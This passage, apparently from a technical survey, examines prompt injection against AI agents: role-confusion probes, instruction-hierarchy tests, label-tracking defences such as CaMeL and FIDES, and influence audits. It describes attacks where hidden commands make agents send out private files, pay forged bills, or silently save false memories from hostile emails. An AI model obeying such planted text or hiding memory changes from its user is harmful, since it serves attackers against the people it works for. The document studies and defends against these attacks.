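To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and put each one in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by the tags' effect on the model. In real conversations, users' messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the tag. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the user probability "Userness" and the tool probability "Toolness".

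They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations, and measured them once with the correct user tags and once with tool tags:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

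Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the tool tags, though it would have dropped to almost nothing if the model had relied on the tags to identify roles. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. The same thing could happen in the shop, where a customer's "please refund order 1182" sounds just like an employee's request. Even if the software correctly delivered the ticket in a tool message, the model might still represent the sentence mainly as something its user had typed.

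As a long system message goes on, the probe classifies its text less and less strongly as system text, and inserting new system tags doesn't help. This may be why models tend to neglect long system prompts.

To find out whether role confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The command was the same in all 1,000 trials, but the text around it varied, presenting it for instance as coming from the user or as tool output. They measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. They also devised an attack based on role confusion, which often worked on models that resisted standard attacks.

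The trials don't fully prove that confusion caused the failures. The surrounding text may have raised the command's Userness while also making it more persuasive in other ways. But Userness still predicted the attack's success after the researchers controlled for the source the text claimed to have. All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack, so the 70% figure should not be read as a typical failure rate. In a separate test with standard injections, gpt-oss-20b failed 26% of the time, while the other models failed at most 2% of the time.

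### Better behaviour without better perception

IH-Challenge measures how a model behaves, while role probes measure how it represents text. A model's behaviour may improve while it remains confused about sources, as seems to be the case with the gpt-oss models. OpenAI trained them to follow an instruction hierarchy, and the training had some effect. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of 14 open models, found that gpt-oss usually followed a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a later instruction from another source, whereas the Qwen models usually followed the later one. Yet gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b had the highest Userness in tool tags of the four models that Ye and colleagues probed.

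Ye and colleagues explain the combination by distinguishing two ways a model can resist an injection. It can identify the text as tool output and disregard any instruction in it, or it can recognise the instruction as a familiar kind of attack. Recognition fails on unfamiliar attacks, and it can also make a model refuse a user who has a good reason to upload a private file. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on recognition, which they call memorisation.

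That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-5-Mini-R did better on attacks and tasks that were not in its training, so it must have learned more than a list of attacks. The published results don't show whether it learned to use the role tags or just became more suspicious in general. Role probes could help, but OpenAI has not released the model, and Ye and colleagues probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

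Later work has also raised doubts about the probes. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) used the same training method on Gemma and Qwen models, and the best results from that method were significantly worse than those from the paper's own role probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method to detect prompt injections in newer Qwen and Gemma models. The adapted probes scored between 0.631 and 0.822, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That study measured how closely text in user messages resembled system text, so it doesn't directly repeat the original experiment. But both papers suggest that a probe's reading depends a good deal on how researchers build the probe, and that a poor reading doesn't prove the model lacks the information.

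A model can also fail to use information it has. Zverev and colleagues probed ordinary models without ASIDE and could reliably separate instructions from data after the first few layers of processing, but those models still followed many injected instructions.

Without using probes, Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its position, its role and a line of text naming its source. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, they put an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, either in the system or developer message or in a user message with the same written label. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often in the system or developer message than in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models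 followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. Moving a rule into a more privileged role may therefore do less than a developer expects, at least on open models like these. The developer may not notice, because at most 3% of the replies mentioned the conflict.

### How far this applies to newer models

Commercial models have improved since these experiments, though unevenly. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 configurations in 2026 and found that, on average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but the user over tool output only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output, and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2% of them. Grok 4.20 followed the system message over the user 92.7% of the time, but the user over tool output only 61.2% of the time. How well a model follows system prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether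 it will follow instructions in tool output, such as a customer's ticket.

The pattern of failures fits Ye and colleagues' explanation fairly well. A model that ignored instructions because they came from a tool should ignore harmless and harmful ones alike. But on average, models resisted 80.3% of the instructions to disclose information and only 49.8% of those to change the format or language of a reply. For GPT 5.2, the figures were 99.6% and 70.5%. The models may have been recognising dangerous requests more than tracking where text came from. The gap was smaller for GPT 5.4, at 100.0% and 87.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those two models have learned to track sources better or their training covered more kinds of request.

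The leading models of late 2026 are newer still, and low failure rates such as those Anthropic reported for Claude in Chrome make it unwise to apply the 70% figure, or even the 11.7%, to current products. But a low failure rate doesn't show that role confusion has gone away. Nobody has published role-probe results for the leading commercial models, though the companies that own them could run such tests. Until they publish results, it is unclear whether the newest models resist injections because they correctly distinguish the sources of text.

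The shop should therefore use the labels its model provider supports, but not rely on them for anything expensive. Its software should put the ticket in a tool message, inside the recommended quotation block, and keep the developer's instructions short. It should also keep its own record that the text came from a customer, so that the refund tool can check that record directly even if the model mistakes the customer's sentence for an employee's.

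## Tracking trust labels in the software around the model

A customer's words may pass through a summary, a database lookup and a draft email before the assistant requests a refund. The refund tool can check whether a customer influenced the request only if the software has tracked that influence through every step. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data, carrying them through every computation and checking them before sensitive actions. The labels are stored outside the model, where nothing in a ticket can change them. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for this approach in 1976.

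### Two marks and one rule

A simple system needs only two marks. U (untrusted) means that somebody without authority could have written or influenced the data. S (secret) means that only some people may read it. A label is the set of marks on a piece of data, so the four possible labels are {}, {U}, {S} and {U,S}. Data with the empty label is trusted and public.

Anything a program or model produces carries every mark that any of its inputs carried. If it makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

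*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*).

Before a sensitive action, the software checks that each argument's label contains only marks the tool accepts for that argument. If an email tool accepts only S in its recipient field, an address labelled {} or {S} passes, but one labelled {U} or {U,S} does not.

The mark S doesn't identify who may read the data, so many systems replace it with a list of permitted readers. Only people who may read both of two documents may then read a result based on them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that handles Alex's unanswered email. One message, which Alex and Priya may read, contains sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures. A reply based on both messages has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The same calculation thus prevents an accidental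 disclosure even though nobody attacked the agent.

### The calculation for one ticket

Suppose an employee types "answer the ticket about order 1182". The ticket is labelled {U} because anyone can write to the shop, and the customer record is labelled {S}. For simplicity, assume that the ticket contains nothing confidential and that the record leaves out the names and delivery notes that customers type themselves. When the assistant summarises the ticket and the record together, the summary is labelled {U} ∪ {S} = {U,S}.

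The shop's email tool has two rules. The recipient's address must not carry the label U, and if the content carries the label S, the recipient must be allowed to read the record, which only the shop's staff and the customer it describes may do.

| Email | Recipient's label | Content's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, to the address in the customer's record | {S} | {U,S} | Allowed, because customers may read their own records |
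| Summary, to an address given in the ticket | {U} | {U,S} | Blocked, because a stranger may have chosen the address |
| Summary, to the courier at an address the developer entered | {} | {U,S} | Blocked, because the courier may not read the record |
| Ticket text only, to the courier at the same address | {} | {U} | Allowed |
| Standard acknowledgement, to an address given in the ticket | {U} | {} | Blocked, although it would reveal nothing |

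The first email may still contain something false from the ticket, because the rules control who receives the shop's data but don't check whether the email is correct.

These results depend on the recipient's address keeping its own label, which is lost if the model types the address. The software can't trace which parts of the context influenced what the model typed, so it keeps one label for the whole conversation and adds the marks of each new message to it. The conversation starts at {}, becomes {U} when the ticket arrives and {U,S} when the record arrives. Everything the model writes after that is labelled {U,S}, including a greeting, a refund amount copied from the wiki and the customer's address. The tool would then block all five emails, because every recipient would carry U.

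The shop can still send the first email if the model refers to the address in the record for order 1182 instead of writing out the address itself. The software then copies the address from the database with its label, {S}. The order number must also be trusted. Here it comes from the employee's request. If the model had taken it from the ticket, the customer could have chosen whose record the software opened, so the address's label would include U.

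The decision to send the email is still untrusted, because the model made it after reading the ticket. A stricter policy would require both the decision and the address to be trusted. The assistant would then have to choose its steps before any model that can use tools reads the ticket.

### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

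When a tool returns the ticket, the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. If the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller sends the ticket to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the employee when the privileged model instructs it to. The controller can pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it does.

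Willison described the proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat the protection. It also relies on users not pasting in text from somebody else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) illustrates in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the model may return the attacker's address. The assistant will then send the document there, even though the attacker influenced only the address used in the plan and not the plan itself.

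### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to track those values as well. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model for an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
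4. The interpreter records which values each new value came from, where the data originated and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that inspects the call and its arguments, then allows or denies it and gives a reason.

In the example with Bob, the address came from the notes, so it is untrusted. The policy lets the program read the notes but send the document only to a trusted address. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it can be a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer. In that case, the company that provides the privileged model never receives the user's private data.

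CaMeL needs people to write and maintain its security policies, and users may tire of being asked to approve actions. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems and states that prompt injection is not fully solved. CaMeL also fixes its plan before it reads any data, which makes it difficult to handle open-ended requests such as "do whatever this ticket needs".

### FIDES

FIDES, Microsoft's label tracker, lets the model choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call this model the planner. In the shop, FIDES would handle a ticket as follows:

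1. A tool returns the ticket with a separate label on each field. FIDES stores the customer's text in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name, along with any trusted fields, such as the date.
2. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. FIDES inserts the text when the call runs and keeps its label, so an email can have an untrusted body although the recipient and the decision to send it are trusted.
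3. If the planner needs a fact from the ticket, it can ask a quarantined model for a yes or no, or for a choice from a list.
4. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. The conversation then becomes untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.
5. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. One basic policy requires the decision and its arguments to be trusted, and another requires every recipient to be allowed to read the data.

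Step 3 limits how much information an attacker can pass to the planner. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits: one bit for yes or no, and about 1.6 bits for "refund, replacement or question". That is too little for a hidden instruction, so a developer may decide to accept such answers in sensitive actions. But if "yes" alone triggers a refund, a dishonest customer can get one by controlling that single bit. The shop could safely use the answer to choose which form the assistant opens, but not to decide whether to give a refund.

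Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, although Microsoft is considering a stricter default. The fallback should be the less trusted category, as with the Atlas address bar.

GitHub's MCP server can also label its results if a user turns the feature on. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. According to Microsoft, such labels would stop the attack that Invariant demonstrated, because a policy can forbid an agent that has read both untrusted and private data from posting in public. However, the server gives everything in a private repository the same label, so it would also mark a stranger's text as trusted if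 a colleague had pasted it there.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could still open a variable and act on what it read. No attack succeeded with the checks on, even against an ordinary agent that tracked labels but didn't hide text. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and hiding the text mainly helps an agent complete more tasks under them.

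The result of zero successful attacks depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted successes. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the software could not label an attacker's text as trusted. Developers of a real application have no list of the fields that attackers will use. Costa and colleagues also excluded some cases that AgentDojo scores as successful attacks, such as Slack messages that their policy permitted.

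The checks also stopped honest work. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks with the checks off and 42% with them on, while FIDES completed 50%. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

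CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on 629 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system let a few attacks through and completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

### A proof that covers every program

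A bug in a tracker can cause a label to be lost. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) set out to prove that their tracker does not lose labels. They created the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents with commands to send a message to a model, receive the reply, make a temporary copy of a conversation and clear it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If the model replies with code, the code runs with the conversation's label.

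A programmer can then write the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model about the ticket there, and returns only the labelled answer. Other tasks can use different arrangements with the same tracker.

The main theorem is a noninterference theorem. If the same program runs twice and only the untrusted text differs, the results that don't carry U are the same. In the shop, a customer could rewrite a ticket however they liked without changing a recipient's address that the software labels {S}. The theorem also protects secrets, because changing one can't change a result that doesn't carry S.

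The exact statement allows for two complications. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results. Untrusted text may also affect whether a program finishes, for example by causing a check to stop it. If *p*(*r*) and *p*′(*r*) are the probabilities of a visible result *r* in the two cases, and *d* and *d*′ are the chances that the program doesn't finish, then

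½ Σ |*p*(*r*) − *p*′(*r*)| ≤ (*d* + *d*′)/2.

If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the probabilities are identical. If it fails to finish 2% of the time in one case and 4% in the other, the probabilities can differ by at most 3% on this measure.

Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers every program in the calculus, including code that a model writes during a run. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it follows the rules of the calculus. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools, because the theorem does not cover mistakes such as labelling a stranger's ticket as trusted.

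### Endorsement

Some useful tasks require breaking the rules. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the account number have to come from the file, which is untrusted. Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat such data as trusted for a stated purpose. The shop endorses the address a customer gave at sign-up when it agrees to send that customer's mail there, perhaps after the customer has clicked a confirmation link.

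In LLMbda, endorsement is a command that removes the label U from a value, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category for use in the subject line of a reply. An attacker could make the model choose the wrong category but could not write the subject line. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, since removing U from a value does not remove S.

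Garby and colleagues used the language to build an agent called Randori. It first practises on invented data, so it can learn from its errors without reading anything an outsider wrote. It then writes its final program, including any endorsements, before it sees the real data. An injection in that data therefore cannot add an endorsement, though the model may already have endorsed more than it should.

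Randori was tested on 16 AgentDojo banking tasks, with nine attacks, three models and three repetitions. The attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, however, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The other, harder pairings account for 423 runs, and the failure rate on those is about 0.5%, compared with 0.15% overall.

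Both failures involved the same task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, but the attacker had replaced the bill with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and paid it. Labels can't prevent this, because a real bill and a false one in the same file have the same label. Comparing the account number with the supplier's known details might prevent it. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorsement command, Randori blocked the attack, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

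### Leaks in earlier trackers

Garby and colleagues also examined CaMeL's code and found that its labels can miss information revealed by a branch the program doesn't take. Suppose a program starts with the public note "standard customer" and changes it to "under review" only if a secret fraud file mentions the customer. The tracker marks the note secret if it changes. If it doesn't change, the tracker has no step to record and leaves the note public, even though "standard customer" now reveals that the file doesn't mention the customer. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. LLMbda prevents it by stopping a program when a decision based on secret data is about to change something public.

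The second weakness is that a tracker can't protect what happens outside it. When one of CaMeL's programs fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter prompts the model to try again. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret a little at a time. CaMeL hides parts of the error messages to reduce this risk, but without a proof that this works.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar gap between agents that each use CaMeL. One agent reads a planted instruction in a database and correctly treats it as untrusted. But when the text becomes part of an email agent's task, that agent's privileged model reads it directly and may follow it.

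FIDES deliberately tracks only the data that an agent copies from place to place, not what an observer could infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing those inferences would rule out almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues accept that such choices can be defended, but object that a reviewer can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. They prefer to make each exception a visible command.

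### Whether labels spread until little is allowed

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. This can happen quickly. One ticket was enough to block all five of the shop's emails.

The utility figures largely support the objection. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. With the checks on, its completion rate fell from 66.7% to 37.5% using GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% using MiMo-v2.5. They also cite results on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), whose system completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL with its policies completed 7.

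The banking result comes from only 16 tasks, and the 37.5% has a margin of error of about ±27 percentage points. "Half" is therefore a rough estimate, but the drop appeared with both models and in other systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. The disagreement may be partly about which loss people measure, because separating its two models lowers performance much less than enforcing the policies does.

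With GPT-5.2 and tracking always on, Randori completed 75% of the same tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL did with its checks on. This is good evidence that tracking doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness. But Randori could endorse data, and its tools had looser policies than CaMeL's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better tracking.

The loss from these checks also varies with the work. Costa and colleagues distinguished tasks whose steps follow from the user's request and tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. The second kind made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. FIDES lost 4.5 percentage points to its checks on office tasks, 12.5 on banking and 16.2 on Slack. The shop should expect a loss nearer the higher end, because "deal with this ticket" is the second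 kind of task, unlike "send this customer a summary".

Blocking a task is sometimes correct. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, so an agent that completes all of them would also let an attacker who can edit the file direct payments.

### How the designers reply

Designers can limit the spread of labels by changing how they arrange the system. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that divided up tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of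 agents. If every agent is connected to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Even the best arrangement only reduced the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled ways to remove labels.

Another approach is to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the result. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs those are. In a test with a small Qwen model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Because of such misses, the remaining labels aren't guaranteed to be complete, which may be acceptable for a draft but is harder to justify for a payment. Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method, which picks out the influential messages and then has the model answer again with only those in its context. The new answer needs only their labels, because the other messages weren't in the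 context when the model produced it.

A system can also help an agent continue after a check blocks one of its calls. *APPA* (2026) works out which approved steps would make the call acceptable, such as getting permission from someone authorised to give it. It can also move part of a task into a separate branch, so that untrusted text there doesn't affect the main conversation.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that studies usually compare agents with and without tracking unfairly. The studies count a task as failed if a tracker blocks one of its steps, but let unprotected agents take every step without asking, as if a person had approved them all. Many real products do ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, requests it for any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and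 colleagues therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. By that measure, even simple tracking helped on AgentDojo, reducing approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid blocked steps. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs, and with no approvals it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. These results are a strong argument for Prudentia in a product that would otherwise ask about every sensitive action. The argument is weaker for a product that would otherwise act without asking, because each approval is then an extra interruption. The approval count also doesn't measure whether people approve the right things.

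Much of Prudentia's reduction in user approvals can come from endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. That would suit the shop when a warehouse manager emails a recall notice from a phone and then logs in to confirm it. But if a customer's ticket lists ten refunds, the employee should approve each one separately, because endorsing the ticket would let a stranger direct payments.

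## Labels that are lost or go out of date

The shop may label a ticket correctly when it arrives but treat its contents wrongly a week later, for example because the assistant copied part of the ticket into a note without the label. A label can also go out of date when the facts that justified it change. In ForcedLeak, a domain was still approved after its registration had lapsed and Salesforce no longer owned it.

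### Text that loses its source

The stranger's ticket repeats the warehouse manager's recall notice with a different batch number. The software labels the ticket untrusted, and the assistant answers it safely. But the assistant may also save a note for later tickets: "Refund kettles from batch 7731 without waiting for a return." If the software files the note as the application's own work, the assistant will find it the following week and read it as a shop rule.

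The assistant wrote the note in its own words, which removed much of the evidence that could help correct this mistake. A search for sentences copied from the ticket may find nothing. A label tracker would give the note the ticket's label, but that label lasts beyond the session only if the software stores it with the note.

Ordinary software can lose a label in the same way. Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw AI "Log Poisoning" Vulnerability Allows Malicious Content Injection* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, the AI agent from the Cline incident. OpenClaw's own software wrote its logs, but outsiders could get text of their choice into them, and the agent might later read that text as reliable information for troubleshooting. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

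### Tracing influence after the event

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a program that tries to recover such lost connections. It audits the record of an agent's work after the agent has finished:

1. NeuroTaint builds a graph of what the agent read, saved and did. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels in the same record, and it restores them when a later session retrieves the text.
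2. For each sensitive action, it compares the action's arguments with every untrusted source that could have reached them. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in any small part of a long source.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained neutral text. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

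The last step is for cases where outside text changes an agent's action without appearing in it. For example, a ticket might lead the shop's assistant to issue a refund instead of sending a replacement, and the refund call would contain only an order number and an amount.

To measure shared wording, NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 is enough for a match. To compare meaning, it turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The usual threshold for this score is 0.60, but text retrieved from memory has to reach 0.85.

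Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. In ten of the 13 misses, paraphrasing or a delay in memory had made the connection too weak to detect, and the other three involved influence on a decision. NeuroTaint did worst on Mem0, a widely used memory system, where it found seven of ten influences.

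FIDES, given the same lists of sources and sensitive actions, found 108 of the influences and raised 106 false alarms. The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage, because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for. On two existing benchmarks, the two systems scored almost the same. FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to block actions that untrusted text *could* have influenced, so some of its "false alarms" are correct under its own rules.

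The precision would also be lower in an application where real influences are rare. NeuroTaint raised an alarm in 8% of the scenarios without an influence. At that rate, if only one sensitive action in 100 were influenced, about nine in ten alarms would be false. Most of the false alarms came from deliberately difficult cases, though, so the false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary use.

A customer's ticket should influence the reply, so even a correct alarm doesn't show that anything went wrong, and someone still has to judge each case. Cai and colleagues gave that job to a second model. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, confirmed 89.5% of the 200 real influences and no false ones. An audit comes too late to stop a refund, but it could help the shop find every note that a fraudulent ticket had affected.

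### Counting the untrusted steps behind a value

Agent-Sentry checks an action before it happens. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent state where it got each argument of a tool call. From these statements their software calculates 17 measurements, including the "untrusted hop depth", which is the number of successive untrusted retrievals behind a value. For a value *v* that came from one source,

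- *d*(*v*) = 0 if the source is trusted;
- *d*(*v*) = 1 + the largest *d* among the inputs to that retrieval if the source is untrusted.

If a value has several sources, the software uses the one with the greatest depth.

Suppose an employee gives the assistant a ticket number. The assistant reads the ticket, finds a parcel number in it, enters that in the courier's tracking tool and gets back an address. The ticket number has a depth of 0, the parcel number 1 and the address 2. Sequeira and Iqbal call a depth of 2 or more the signature of a "laundered injection", in which hostile text passes through several sources before it leads to an action. Such a depth is only a warning sign, since the assistant would make the same two lookups for an honest customer.

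This formula restarts the count at zero whenever a value comes from a trusted source. If the shop classed its store of notes as trusted, the batch number in the stranger's note would have a depth of 0, even though it came from a ticket. The count also relies on the model to report its sources correctly, and Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that an attacker may influence those reports. Their software checks whether a value appears word for word in earlier untrusted text, which catches a copied account number more easily than a paraphrased claim.

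Agent-Sentry combines the measurements in a classifier trained on past runs, which allows an action, blocks it or leaves it undecided. A list of known values from trusted sources settles some of the undecided actions, and a language model judges the rest. Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version that replaces the trained classifier with rules based on hand-written checks. They tested both on recorded runs of seven agents, some from 5,380 runs on their own tasks and others from 670 runs on the tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn:

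| Test runs | Version | Data used to fit it | Ordinary runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tasks | Classifier | Other runs of the same set | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Existing benchmarks | Classifier | Own tasks only | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Existing benchmarks | Rules | Own tasks only | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Existing benchmarks | Rules | Other runs of the same set | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Existing benchmarks | Rules | The test runs themselves | 95.1% | 94.3% |

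The last row, which appears in the paper's abstract, is the least informative about new tasks because the system had already seen the runs it was tested on. The second and third rows are closer to what a developer would face when users ask for something new. All five rows describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the hop count contributes.

Sequeira and Iqbal attribute much of the drop on the existing benchmarks to requests whose details, such as an account number, have to be read from an untrusted file. A payment the user asked for then looks much like an injected one. "Deal with this ticket" also leaves the details to untrusted text, so the shop should expect results closer to the lower figures.

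### False memories

Many agents save notes about their users and read them in later sessions. An outsider who gets a false note saved can influence those sessions without sending anything else. Microsoft's study of pre-filled links found companies trying this with buttons that users clicked, but an attacker may need only the user's email address.

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a hostile email could put a false fact or preference into an agent's memory (*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*). They placed one hostile email among harmless ones in a test inbox and had the agent process the inbox. The false memories covered five kinds of harm: health and safety, financial loss, misleading information, cybersecurity and disrupted work. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a separate session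 after the email had left the context.

A model trained for the purpose wrote the emails. Across 56 test cases, the results depended partly on whether the agent was checking the inbox on a schedule or at the user's request:

| Model | Saved, on a schedule | Full success, on a schedule | Saved, at user's request | Full success, at user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
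| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

MiniMax-M2.5 did well in the last column because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, where the user could see that it had changed its memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may find such changes harder to notice as agents get better at working silently.

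Five simpler, hand-written attacks never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save anything. Ye and colleagues argue that the models were recognising familiar attacks, which fits this result, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The later effects are probably stronger than those of an average false memory, because Zhang and colleagues put the false memory from each of 200 cases directly into an agent's store and kept only the 108 cases that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. They also assumed that the email had reached the inbox. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports a test with a connected Gmail account in which the emails passed the normal spam filters and the agent saved the attacker's instructions more than half the time.

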